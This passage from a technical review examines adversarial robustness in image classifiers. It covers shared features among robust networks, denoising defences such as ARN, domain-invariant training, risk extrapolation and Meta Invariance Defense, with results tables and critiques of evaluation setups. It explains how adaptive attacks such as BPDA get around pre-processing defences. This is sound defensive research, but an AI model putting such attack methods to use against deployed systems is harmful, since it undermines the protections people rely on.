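The transfer results can also be explained without shared robust features. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) attribute them to two properties of the surrogate. These are smoothness, meaning how little the gradient of the loss changes as the image changes, and gradient similarity, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the attacked network's. They prove a lower bound on transfer success that rises with both. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset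 of ImageNet, as the training budget grew, smoothness improved quickly and then levelled off, while gradient similarity fell steadily. This would make transfer improve at first and later decline, as Springer and colleagues observed.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, which doesn't train on adversarial images, produced even better surrogates than adversarial training. In targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 VGG-16 at 8/255, the success rate was 32.7% with an ordinary surrogate, 52.4% with an adversarially trained one and 65.7% with one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation. So better transfer doesn't by itself show that a surrogate has learned more widely shared features. The penultimate-layer measurements are more direct evidence of shared features, although a smoother surrogate might improve those scores too.

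Shared features are a disadvantage for a defender whichever explanation is right. Springer and colleagues also attacked five networks adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3. Attacks built on an ordinary surrogate hardly transferred to these networks, but success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust. The perturbations were larger than those used in training, but Mądry and colleagues saw the same pattern with perturbations within the training budget.

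A robust feature is harder for an attacker to change. But if many models share it, an attacker who finds a perturbation that changes it on one model can expect the same perturbation to work on the others. Switching to shared robust features therefore helps a developer more against attackers who use ordinary surrogate models than against those who train robust ones.

### The 2025 re-examination

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, re-tested the claims of Jones and colleagues, who had compared features but not predictions, relied heavily on CKA and used only ImageNet. Klabunde and colleagues compared seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet, four on a 100-class subset of it and seven on CIFAR-10. They trained most of the networks themselves, with L2 budgets from 0 to 3 (0 to 1 on CIFAR-10), and always compared networks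 with the same budget.

They compared features using CKA and three other scores. Procrustes similarity rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between the two networks' sets of ten images nearest to a given image. Representation topology divergence compares the overall shape of the two sets of activations, such as how they cluster. Rotating, reflecting or rescaling the activations doesn't change any of the four scores.

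On ImageNet, all four measures supported the earlier finding that features become more similar as robustness increases, although some gave lower absolute similarity than Jones and colleagues had found. On the other two datasets, the finding did not hold for original images, where only Jaccard similarity had a statistically significant correlation with robustness. With rebuilt images, features became more similar as robustness increased on all three datasets.

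The CIFAR-10 result may partly reflect how the networks were trained. Klabunde and colleagues used almost the same recipe as for ImageNet, and three of the seven networks trained at ε = 1 classified only 57% to 60% of clean images correctly. The ResNet-18 that Nanda and colleagues trained at the same ε reached 80.4%. Poorly trained networks might fail to become similar to each other for reasons unrelated to robustness. Poor training can't explain the result on the 100-class subset, where clean accuracy was reasonable, but similarity there was already high, which left less room for it to rise.

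Predictions gave clearer evidence against robust networks converging on one solution, because the networks agreed less often on the labels of original images as robustness increased. Lower accuracy probably explains some of this, since networks that make more mistakes have more opportunities to disagree. On ImageNet, ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell from 69.8% with ordinary training to 53.1% at ε = 3. But Klabunde and colleagues show that agreement could have been much higher even with the networks' lower accuracies. They also report that agreement rose relative to the range possible at those accuracies, although they consider the lower end of that range unrealistic.

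Klabunde and colleagues then tested whether the disagreement came from the features. If it did, two networks should have had less similar features on the images where their predictions differed. For the most robust ImageNet networks, three of the four measures showed the opposite, and Jaccard similarity was only slightly lower for those images. The researchers next replaced the final layer, which turns features into labels, with a new linear layer and trained only that layer for 30 epochs on ordinary ImageNet images. The resulting networks lost some clean accuracy and robustness, but they agreed more often than the original robust networks and more often than ordinary ones, except for some pairs that included the weak ResNet-18. The robust networks' features were therefore similar enough to support similar predictions, but adversarial training hadn't produced final layers that used them in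 the same way.

### Cause, effect or artefact

Part of the rise in similarity comes from how researchers measure it. The choice of images matters more than the choice of formula, because Klabunde and colleagues' four measures broadly agreed on a given dataset, whereas the rise appeared consistently only on rebuilt images. These images may favour robust networks. In Klabunde and colleagues' examples, an image rebuilt from an ordinary network looks almost exactly like the unrelated image it started from. It is in effect a targeted adversarial example, so a second ordinary network's different response to it mostly confirms that such attacks transfer poorly. An image rebuilt from a robust network visibly contains parts of the original, such as the fins and texture of a fish, and most competent classifiers should respond to those. Two robust networks can therefore score highly even if they don't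 use exactly the same features.

Model stitching, a different kind of test, gives some support for a real increase. It connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and checks whether the combination still works. Ordinary stitching had suggested that robust and non-robust networks were functionally similar. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) uses a stricter version that accounts for the networks' invariances. On CIFAR-10, similarity was consistently higher between robust networks than in any other pairing.

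Comparisons of robustness can also mislead. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks on MNIST. They ranked the training methods by accuracy under the attack used in training and by how stable the networks' internal representations were under attack, and the two rankings were opposite. But the attacks differed in strength. At the same nominal budget, one lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 23.2 percentage points and another by only 5.5. When every network faced the same attack, the two rankings agreed.

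Adversarial training best explains the remaining increase in similarity, because researchers in these experiments set the training budget before measuring similarity. A plausible mechanism is that adversarial training discourages features that small perturbations can reverse, leaving fewer features for networks to learn. Robustness doesn't fully determine which features a network learns, as the networks trained with TRADES and MART show.

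There is little evidence that similarity causes robustness. None of these studies tested this directly by training networks to be more alike and checking whether they became more robust. High similarity on original images is not enough to make networks robust. Nanda and colleagues' two ordinary networks had a CKA of 0.97, yet an ordinary network in the same study classified none of the attacked images correctly at an L2 budget of 1. Agreement between ordinary models is therefore a poor guide to which features are robust. Agreement between robust models may be a better guide, but the developer would have to train robust models first.

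## Training an encoder to discard the attack type

A developer can also look for features that stay the same across attacks, without needing a set of robust models. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2021 with the adversarial noise removing network (ARN), which cleans each image before the classifier receives it. An encoder turns the image into features, and a decoder turns them back into an image. ARN doesn't change the classifier's weights, so a developer can add it to a model already in use. Later work exposed serious weaknesses in defences of this kind.

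### How the network learns

Training needs original images $x$ and attacked copies $\tilde{x}_k$, made with $K$ known attacks. Besides the encoder $E$ and decoder $G$, there are two networks that only help with training. One is the attack discriminator $D$, which reads the features and gives each attack a probability. If $D_k$ is its probability for attack $k$, it learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{D} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log D_k(E(\tilde{x}_k))$$

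The encoder tries to make the discriminator's task impossible by minimising a confusion loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{att} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log D_j(E(\tilde{x}_k))$$

This loss is lowest when the discriminator assigns every attack the probability $1/K$, which is no better than chance. If the loss instead rewarded the encoder for wrong predictions, a discriminator choosing between two attacks might be wrong every time, and reversing its predictions would still identify the attack from the features. The discriminator also has to keep training, since an encoder can defeat a weak one without removing the traces of the attack.

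The confusion loss covers only the attacks used in training. A very different attack could produce features unlike any the decoder has had to handle. To reduce this risk, a third loss pulls the distribution of features under each attack, $P_k$, towards a standard Gaussian:

$$\mathcal{L}_{nor} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_k\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Ideally, features from an unseen attack will fall in the same region, but the loss does not guarantee this.

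An encoder could satisfy the confusion loss by giving every image the same features. The reconstruction loss prevents this by comparing the rebuilt image with the original, pixel by pixel:

$$\mathcal{L}_{mse} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|G(E(\tilde{x}_k)) - x\big\|_2^2$$

It also penalises an encoder that gives an attacked cat the features of a clean dog, which matching distributions alone would allow. But a decoder trained only on squared error tends to produce blurry textures, and the classifier may misread them. The second helper network, an image discriminator $D_I$, therefore learns to tell rebuilt images from originals, and the decoder is penalised by $\mathcal{L}_{adv} = -\sum_k \log D_I(G(E(\tilde{x}_k)))$ when it fails to pass for real. The full objectives are

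$$\mathcal{L}_E = \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{nor} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{att} + \mathcal{L}_{mse} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_G = \theta\,\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{mse}$$

The three weights are 1,000 times larger for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs than for MNIST, so they would probably need retuning for a new dataset. None of the losses uses the class label, so the features keep what the classifier needs only because they must keep enough to reconstruct the whole image, including the background.

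### Results on unseen attacks

Zhou and colleagues trained ARN on two attacks and tested it on others. In the main version, both training attacks were forms of PGD, one targeted and one untargeted, so the discriminator only had to tell these two apart. The table compares the percentage of images misclassified with this version, adversarial training, and HGD, an earlier denoiser. JSMA alters a few influential pixels, and the spatial attack moves pixels instead of changing their colours.

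| Dataset and attack | Adversarial training | HGD | ARN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 1.19 | 1.36 | 1.16 |
| MNIST, targeted PGD (seen) | 8.38 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| MNIST, AutoAttack | 12.60 | 2.43 | 2.38 |
| MNIST, targeted JSMA | 28.59 | 50.62 | 16.75 |
| MNIST, untargeted spatial | 21.55 | 21.32 | 9.08 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 12.86 | 10.41 | 8.21 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted PGD (seen) | 51.02 | 39.44 | 38.66 |
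| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 53.66 | 42.34 | 38.94 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted spatial | 44.86 | 42.89 | 36.81 |

The paper highlights that ARN reduced JSMA error on MNIST to 16.75%, from 50.62% with HGD. HGD was the best earlier denoiser on most of the MNIST attacks but the worst on this one. The error was 36.49% with APE-G, another denoiser, and 19.81% with DOA, a form of adversarial training against stickers placed on the image. On CIFAR-10, DOA beat ARN under JSMA, with 23.26% error against 35.49%. ARN's advantage was clearer when the attacker exceeded the perturbation budget used in training. When the MNIST budget rose from 0.3 to 0.4, untargeted PGD caused 15.27% error with ARN and 75.79% with HGD.

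Training on more varied attacks helped against unseen ones. On MNIST, replacing targeted PGD with the spatial attack in training cut the error under FWA, an unseen attack that moves brightness between nearby pixels, from 25.79% to 16.32%, but raised it from 1.85% to 3.66% under untargeted PGD.

The traffic-sign attacks were all printed-style patches made by a single method. After training on two patches, ARN had errors of 6.90% and 6.03% on two new ones, compared with 61.21% and 56.03% without a defence. This is weaker evidence about unseen attacks, because the new patches came from the same method.

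ARN also worked with classifiers it had not been trained with. The researchers put the version trained on attacks against ResNet-110 in front of a Wide-ResNet and a VGG-19. Untargeted PGD attacks built on each classifier produced errors of 33.38% and 36.15%, respectively, slightly below the 38.66% for ResNet-110.

Removing the losses one at a time on CIFAR-10 supports the explanation of what each does. Without the confusion loss, ARN did worse against AutoAttack, PGD with a larger budget and the spatial attack. Without the Gaussian loss, accuracy fell sharply under the spatial attack, which differs most from PGD. Removing the image discriminator's loss changed the results only slightly. These tests support the claim that discarding the attack type helps against new attacks, but only when the attacker ignores the denoiser.

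### The model behind each attack

The undefended classifiers misclassified 100% of the images in nearly every test, which indicates that the attacks were built on those classifiers. Zhou and colleagues' published code works the same way, with one script that creates and saves the attacked images and another that passes them through ARN and then the classifier. So in the main tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier but none of ARN.

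The adversarially trained model seems to have been tested against stronger attacks than ARN was. Its error on CIFAR-10 under untargeted PGD was 51.02%, which almost certainly comes from attacks on its own weights. Mądry and colleagues found that such attacks do far more damage to a robust network than attacks from an undefended surrogate, and Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, report errors of 43.7% and 15.8% for the two cases. The 51.02% is therefore not directly comparable with ARN's error, and adversarial training might well have had the lower CIFAR-10 error on the same saved images that ARN received.

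Zhou and colleagues also ran harder tests in which the attacker knew about the defence. The next table shows how ARN's error on MNIST under targeted PGD varied with what the attacker built the images against.

| Attack built on | Budget 0.3 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1.29 | – |
| Classifier with APE-G | 1.49 | 3.80 |
| Classifier with HGD | 2.56 | 10.65 |
| Classifier with ARN | 58.52 | 99.95 |

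Attacks on other denoisers hardly transferred to ARN, but an attacker with a copy of ARN raised its error from 1.29% to 58.52%. When the attacker had copies of HGD and APE-G, their errors were 62.50% and 99.84%. Adversarial training had an error of 8.38% under targeted PGD at this budget. If that figure is also white-box, adversarial training was far more robust than any of the denoisers.

On CIFAR-10, the harder test used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which lets an attacker attack through a pre-processing step without computing that step's gradient. The attacker runs the image $x$ through the denoiser $g$, computes the classifier's gradient at $g(x)$ and applies it to $x$ as though the denoiser had changed nothing, which is reasonable because a denoiser's output looks much like its input. ARN's error was 60.47% after 40 steps and 60.75% after 100, both above the 51.02%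 for adversarial training.

The true white-box error is probably higher still. ARN is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker who has its weights can compute the exact gradient. On MNIST, untargeted PGD with BPDA caused 24.65% error, less than half the 58.52% from a targeted attack using the exact gradient. The paper reports no exact-gradient attack on ARN for CIFAR-10.

The lead author soon examined the problem directly in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which put denoisers in front of classifiers that were already adversarially trained. One such classifier kept 43.29% accuracy under white-box PGD on CIFAR-10. Adding APE-G in front of it lowered accuracy to 27.35%, and adding HGD instead lowered it to 7.86%. An attacker could exploit the denoiser itself. Denoising increased the average L1 distance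 between the attacked images and the originals from 7.51 to 18.68.

They traced part of the failure to training on a fixed set of attack images built against the classifier alone, so the denoiser never met attacks on itself. ARN has the same flaw, although they did not test ARN. They then retrained the denoiser, rebuilding the attacks throughout training against the denoiser and classifier together. This brought accuracy back up to 41.65%, still slightly below that of the classifier with no denoiser.

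### Hiding only whether an image was attacked

Domain-invariant adversarial learning (DIAL), the method of Levi and colleagues, avoids this flaw. It trains the classifier itself and generates new attacks against it as training proceeds. A small extra network, the domain classifier, reads the features and guesses whether the image is clean or attacked. It never has to name the attack, and training uses only PGD. The loss for the features is

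$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{nat} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{rob} - r\,\big(\mathcal{L}^{d}_{nat} + \mathcal{L}^{d}_{adv}\big)$$

The first term is the classification loss on clean images. The second is either the classification loss on attacked images (DIAL-CE) or the TRADES penalty on differing outputs (DIAL-KL). The terms in brackets are the domain classifier's losses on clean and attacked images. The domain classifier is trained to lower these losses, but a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient before it reaches the layers that produce the features, so those layers are trained to raise them. The weight $r$ starts small and grows during training.

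Levi and colleagues justify this with a bound from domain adaptation, in which a model trained on one kind of data has to work on another. The bound limits the error on attacked images to a sum that includes the error on clean images and the discrepancy between the two distributions. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, in *One Stone, Two Birds*, also show theoretically that reducing such a discrepancy can lower the expected loss on adversarial examples. But DIAL changes the features, not the images. Even if the features' distributions match, attacked cats could have the features of clean dogs and vice versa, so DIAL relies on $\mathcal{L}_{rob}$ to prevent this. The bound also assumes that the attacked images are fixed, whereas a white-box attacker chooses them after training.

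The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a Wide-ResNet and a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The transfer attacks come from a surrogate trained only on clean images.

| Method | Clean | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1 | 56.3 | 84.2 | 51.5 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 56.6 | 84.1 | 53.1 |
| DIAL-KL | 85.3 | 58.4 | 84.3 | 53.8 |
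| DIAL-CE | 89.6 | 54.3 | 88.6 | 49.9 |

DIAL-KL beat TRADES by 1.8 points under PGD but only 0.7 under AutoAttack. DIAL-CE had the best accuracy on transferred attacks, by more than four points, but it led by about as much on clean images. Every model in the table lost only about one point to these transferred attacks, so DIAL-CE's lead is weak evidence of robustness. Its accuracy was much lower, between 65.3% and 70.3%, when the attacks came from adversarially trained surrogates.

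The domain classifier accounts for only part of DIAL-CE's gain on clean images. Removing it lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and accuracy under PGD by 2.5. The rest of the 4.5-point lead in clean accuracy over adversarial training probably comes from training on clean images as well as attacked ones.

The results on unseen attacks are also mixed, and hiding whether an image was attacked did not reliably improve robustness to new norms. Under L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, DIAL-CE kept 80.5% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for adversarial training, but this gap is again no larger than the gap on clean images. DIAL-KL scored 76.1%, slightly below the 76.6% for TRADES, and it also scored below TRADES under L1 attacks.

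### Later work on invariant features

*Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (2020) had already trained a feature extractor against a discriminator that distinguishes clean images from attacked ones. Whether this method beats plain adversarial training depends on the attack used to test it. In *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Wang, Deng and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10. Under PGD, the method scored 59.4% and plain adversarial training scored 45.6%, but under AutoAttack the method scored 37.3% and plain adversarial training scored 44.0%.

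Their own method splits an image's features into robust features, non-robust features and features that reveal whether the image was attacked. A classifier using the robust features scored 53.6% under AutoAttack, about a point above TRADES. The attack-revealing features detected attacked images almost perfectly, so they proposed sending apparently clean images to an ordinary classifier, which raised clean accuracy from 83.5% to 96.2%. This is risky because an attacker who fools the detector then faces an undefended model, and they report no attack aimed at the detector.

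Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, studied why requiring invariance can hurt performance. They penalised the distance between an image's clean and attacked features. For more than 40% of the network's parameters, the gradient of this penalty opposed the gradient of the classification loss. They attribute this conflict to the half of the penalty that pulls clean features towards attacked ones, so they changed the penalty to move only the attacked features. They also used separate batch normalisation layers for clean and attacked images, because these layers rescale activations using batch averages, which differ between the two kinds of image.

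With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two changes together raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 85.5% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.5% to 49.3%. The original penalty had produced the most invariant features of all the methods measured, with a cosine similarity of 0.9985 between clean and attacked features, so beyond some point, more invariance did not mean more robustness. DIAL's reversed gradient also acts on clean features and may cause a similar conflict.

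These gains are small compared with those from scale. DIAL's best CIFAR-10 result under AutoAttack was 56.8%, from a version that also perturbs the weights during training. This is well below the 2024 record of 73.71%. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) argues that ordinary attacks only partly perturb non-robust features, contrary to an assumption behind methods that separate these from robust features. If so, an encoder may keep a fragile feature because the training attacks never changed it enough to reveal that it is fragile.

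## Treating attacks as training domains: risk extrapolation and meta-learning

A model trained on several attacks has a separate loss under each. Standard multi-attack training averages these losses, which hides the differences between them. A much higher loss under one attack suggests that the model relies on features which that attack changes, so risk extrapolation penalises unequal losses. Meta Invariance Defense leaves one attack out of each training step and tests whether learning from the others also helps against it. Unlike the method of Zhou and colleagues, neither approach needs an extra network to predict the attack from the features.

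### Penalising unequal losses

Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, took risk extrapolation (REx) from domain generalisation and treated each type of attack as a domain. Let $\ell_a$ be the model's average loss on images perturbed by attack $a$, with "no attack" counted as one of the $n$ attacks, and let $\bar{\ell}$ be the mean of these losses. REx minimises the mean plus a weight β times the variance:

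$$\mathcal{L}_{REx} = \bar{\ell} + \beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a}(\ell_a - \bar{\ell})^2$$

Suppose β is 1 and there are two attacks. A model with losses of 0.2 and 0.8 has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.09, so it scores 0.59. A model with losses of 0.5 and 0.55 has a mean of 0.525 and a variance of about 0.0006, so it scores about 0.526. Training minimizes this score, so it favors the second model even though its mean loss is higher.

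Differentiating the objective shows how much each attack's loss counts during training:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{REx}}{\partial \ell_a} = \frac{1}{n}\big(1 + 2\beta(\ell_a - \bar{\ell})\big)$$

For the first model, the weights are 0.2 on the easier attack and 0.8 on the harder one, instead of 0.5 on each. Ibrahim and colleagues usually set β to 10, which would make the weights −2.5 and 3.5. A negative weight makes training raise the loss on the easier attack. With β at 10, any loss more than 0.05 below the mean gets a negative weight. Clean images are usually the easiest case, so REx will probably reduce clean accuracy. The researchers turn on the penalty only after accuracy under the training attacks has levelled off or peaked.

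Equal losses are a weaker requirement than invariant features, because a model could do equally well under two attacks while using different features for each. There were other reasons to doubt REx would work. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison in which domain-generalisation methods often failed to beat simple averaging. These methods also usually assume fixed training domains, but adversarial images change whenever the model's weights do.

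The attacks differ enough that a vision transformer trained to identify which of nine attacks had produced a perturbation was right 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

### How much risk extrapolation helps

Ibrahim and colleagues trained their main REx model on clean images and three attacks: PGD with an L∞ budget; DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the model's decision boundary; and Carlini–Wagner (CW), which looks for a small L2 change that causes an error but has no fixed budget. They also added REx to multi steepest descent (MSD), a 2020 method that builds a single perturbation by trying an L1, an L2 and an L∞ step at each iteration and keeping whichever raises the loss most.

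All the test attacks were white-box. The main measure assumes an attacker who tries every attack on each image and needs only one to succeed. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Test | L∞ PGD training only | Average of losses | Average + REx | MSD | MSD + REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.8 | 80.0 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| L∞ AutoAttack, 8/255 | 44.8 | 33.5 | 43.1 | 42.8 | 44.8 |
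| CW | 17.4 | 14.5 | 29.6 | 17.9 | 20.9 |
| All attacks together | 16.9 | 14.2 | 23.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| Attacks that no model trained on, together | 28.9 | 16.9 | 27.9 | 27.4 | 30.3 |
| Recolouring | 50.5 | 24.5 | 63.5 | 56.0 | 58.2 |
| Moving pixels | 12.1 | 4.0 | 31.8 | 17.6 | 22.7 |

The paper's main result for CIFAR-10 is that accuracy against all attacks together rises from 16.9% to 23.5% with REx, while clean accuracy falls by four points. The 16.9% baseline is the accuracy of the model trained only on L∞ PGD, which did better than either multi-attack method without REx.

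Most of this gain comes from CW, which alone reduces the PGD-only model's accuracy to 17.4%. Unlike the REx model, the PGD-only model had not trained on CW. On attacks that no model had trained on, including AutoAttack and PGD with a larger budget, the PGD-only model was one point ahead of the main REx model. Only MSD with REx beat the PGD-only model on these attacks, by 1.4 points.

The last two rows of the table are better evidence that REx helps against unfamiliar attacks. One attack shifts an image's colours and the other moves its pixels, so neither resembles the training attacks. The main REx model beat the PGD-only model by 13 points on the first and nearly 20 on the second. The choice of training attacks can't explain this, because the model that averaged the losses from the same attacks did worst on both. On ordinary corruptions such as blur and snow, the PGD-only model did best,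 with 52.3% accuracy compared with 48.2% for the main REx model.

On MNIST, Ibrahim and colleagues found that adding REx to average training of a small fully connected network raised accuracy against all attacks together from 3.4% to 25.9%, but lowered clean accuracy from 99.0% to 90.0%. The size of this gain depends heavily on which attacks are included. With a budget of 0.4, REx raised accuracy from 7.1% to 64.8% under DeepFool, but only from 0.6% to 4.0% under PGD. The researchers left this PGD attack out of the combined score because it defeated every model. REx also lowered accuracy under some attacks outside its training set, from 90.3% to 72.6% for PGD with an L1 budget and from 53.6% to 44.0% for PGD with an L2 budget.

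Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gains, because REx also improved accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack. On MNIST, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 42.3% to 58.8%. REx changes only the training loss, so the trained model is an ordinary classifier with no extra component for an adaptive attack to exploit. However, training on PGD, DeepFool and CW took about eight times as much computation as training on three versions of PGD.

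### Holding out an attack in each training step

Meta Invariance Defense (MID; Zhang and colleagues, 2024) draws on meta-learning, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it does better on new ones. In MID, each task is to defend against an attack that was just withheld from training. The idea comes from domain generalisation. *Meta-FC* (2026) describes an earlier method, MLDG, that simulates shifts between domains during training. The paper applies a similar approach to image watermarks that must survive unfamiliar distortions.

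MID has a teacher and a student. The teacher is an ordinary network trained on clean images, with a decoder that turns its features back into images. Its weights stay fixed after training. The student is a second encoder, usually with the same architecture, that learns to produce useful features from attacked images. The finished defence is the student encoder followed by the teacher's classifier.

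If θ stands for the student's weights, one training iteration works as follows:

1. Pick all but one of the attacks in a fixed pool at random, and compute the student's loss $J'(\theta)$ on images perturbed by them.
2. Take one trial gradient step, $\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla J'(\theta)$, without changing the student's actual weights.
3. Compute the loss $J''(\theta')$ of the trial weights on images perturbed by the attack that was left out.
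4. Update the actual weights θ to reduce $J'(\theta) + J''(\theta')$.

Both $J'$ and $J''$ are weighted sums of three consistency losses. Let $x$ be a clean image with label $y$, and $\tilde{x}$ its attacked copy. Let $T$ and $S$ be the teacher's and student's encoders, $G$ the teacher's decoder and $C$ its classifier. The losses are

$$L_{AC} = \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(\tilde{x})\big) \qquad L_{CC} = \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,T(G(S(\tilde{x})))\big) \qquad L_{LC} = \mathrm{CE}\big(C(S(\tilde{x})),\,y\big)$$

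where KL compares features after converting them to probability distributions, and CE is the usual cross-entropy loss for classification. Adversarial consistency, $L_{AC}$, asks the student to give an attacked image the features that the teacher gives the clean one. Cyclic consistency, $L_{CC}$, decodes the student's features into an image, passes it through the teacher's encoder and again compares the result with the teacher's features for the clean image. Label consistency, $L_{LC}$, asks the teacher's classifier to recover the right label from the student's features.

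Adversarial consistency applies to each image, so it is stricter than matching the overall distributions of features. But the teacher is a poor example of robustness because ordinary networks rely partly on non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues found. The student therefore has to reproduce features that an attack may already have altered in the image. It may be able to do this for familiar perturbations by learning to undo them, without relying on features that stay the same under attack.

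### Why the objective favours agreement between attacks

A first-order Taylor expansion shows what the trial step adds. For a small step size α, the loss on the held-out attack is approximately

$$J''\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla J'(\theta)\big) \approx J''(\theta) - \alpha\,\nabla J''(\theta)\cdot\nabla J'(\theta)$$

Adding the loss on the other attacks gives the full objective:

$$J'(\theta) + J''(\theta) - \alpha\,\nabla J''(\theta)\cdot\nabla J'(\theta)$$

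Ordinary training on all the attacks would minimise only the first two terms. The third term lowers the objective when the two gradients point in similar directions, which means the same change to the weights helps against both the held-out attack and the others.

Suppose the student has only two weights, α is 0.1 and the gradient on the training attacks is (1, 2). If the gradient on the held-out attack is also (1, 2), the dot product is 5 and the third term lowers the objective by 0.5. If the held-out gradient is instead (1, −2), the dot product is −3 and the term raises the objective by 0.3. Here, adjusting the second weight to resist the training attacks makes the model worse against the held-out one. MID therefore favours weights at which such conflicts are rare.

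The third term is the dot product of the gradients. Zhang and colleagues describe it as maximising their cosine similarity, but the dot product also grows when the gradients get longer. The derivation concerns gradients with respect to the weights, so it doesn't prove that the resulting features are invariant. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that meta-learning alone only selects stable weights, and they rely on the consistency losses to produce invariant features. Agreement between attacks in the pool also doesn't guarantee agreement with an attack outside it, which is the problem Rosenfeld and colleagues identified for training with few domains.

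### Results of Meta Invariance Defense

Zhang and colleagues tested MID on eight datasets, from MNIST to the full ImageNet, with a default budget of 0.3. The pool contained targeted and untargeted versions of PGD and of MIM, an iterated attack with momentum. The unseen attacks in the main tests were FGSM, BIM, CW, AutoAttack and JSMA. BIM is an iterated form of FGSM, much like PGD without the random start. For the black-box tests, the researchers trained a surrogate with the same architecture as the target.

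The next table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The last row averages eight tests on unseen attacks, which include targeted and untargeted versions of FGSM, BIM and CW. The label "white-box" comes from the paper.

| Attack | Adversarial training, white-box | ARN, white-box | MID, white-box | Adversarial training, black-box | ARN, black-box | MID, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
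| None | 63.2 | 61.8 | 64.5 | – | – | – |
| Untargeted PGD (seen) | 57.7 | 61.3 | 69.9 | 13.9 | 56.7 | 64.8 |
| Untargeted FGSM | 35.7 | 40.7 | 41.6 | 13.8 | 31.0 | 34.4 |
| AutoAttack | 50.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 | 21.2 | 50.2 | 52.0 |
| Targeted JSMA | 56.9 | 68.6 | 65.7 | 59.3 | 64.9 | 60.9 |
| Mean of unseen tests | 53.4 | 56.5 | 57.0 | 35.1 | 53.4 | 55.2 |

MID beats adversarial training by a large margin in the black-box tests, but it beats ARN by only 0.5 points in the white-box tests and 1.7 in the black-box tests. On MNIST, the paper reports white-box averages of 94.77% for MID and 94.75% for ARN, but only ARN's average includes clean images. Over the attacks alone, ARN averages 95.0%, slightly more than MID, mainly because it scored 83.3% under JSMA and MID scored only 58.8%.

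On the full ImageNet, a pre-trained vision transformer fine-tuned with MID had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 53.6% in the white-box test and 52.9% in the black-box test, two to three points above adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 81.9% for the undefended network.

Zhang and colleagues also added MID's components one at a time. The simplest version trained on all the attacks at once and used only label consistency. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy averaged 48.5% across seven of the unseen tests. Holding out an attack in each step raised this to 53.5%, and adding the teacher and the other two consistency losses raised it to 55.8%. But about two thirds of the gain from holding out an attack comes from targeted CW, where accuracy rose from 41.8% to 64.6%. Without that test, holding out an attack adds 2.0 points to the average and the other components add 2.7.

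Most of the extra training time comes from the number of attacks. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took about 2,530 seconds with MID, 2,300 with ordinary training on the same attacks and 590 with adversarial training on PGD alone.

### Which model the attacks targeted

The paper states in one place that the attacks in its white-box tests target the defended model directly, but elsewhere it describes the test images as fixed and generated with the teacher. The results fit the second account much better.

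MID classified 69.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under untargeted PGD but only 64.5% of clean ones. A white-box attack is designed to raise the loss of the model under test, so it should not turn hundreds of that model's wrong predictions into right ones. A small network is also very unlikely to keep 53.3% accuracy under white-box AutoAttack with a budget of 0.3, which is more than nine times the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

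The anomaly was even larger when Zhang and colleagues trained MID on PGD, MIM and BIM and tested it on FGSM. It classified 69.6% of attacked images correctly but only 58.1% of clean ones. The perturbations may reveal the true class, because an untargeted attack pushes an image away from that class, often in a direction typical of it. A network trained on many perturbations generated against one fixed model could learn to infer the class from the direction.

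If the white-box images did come from the teacher, they are really transfer attacks from an undefended model. This would also explain why MID often did worse in the black-box tests, because the student would have trained on perturbations from the teacher, while the black-box images came from a network not used in its training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse results to the defender knowing less about black-box attackers.

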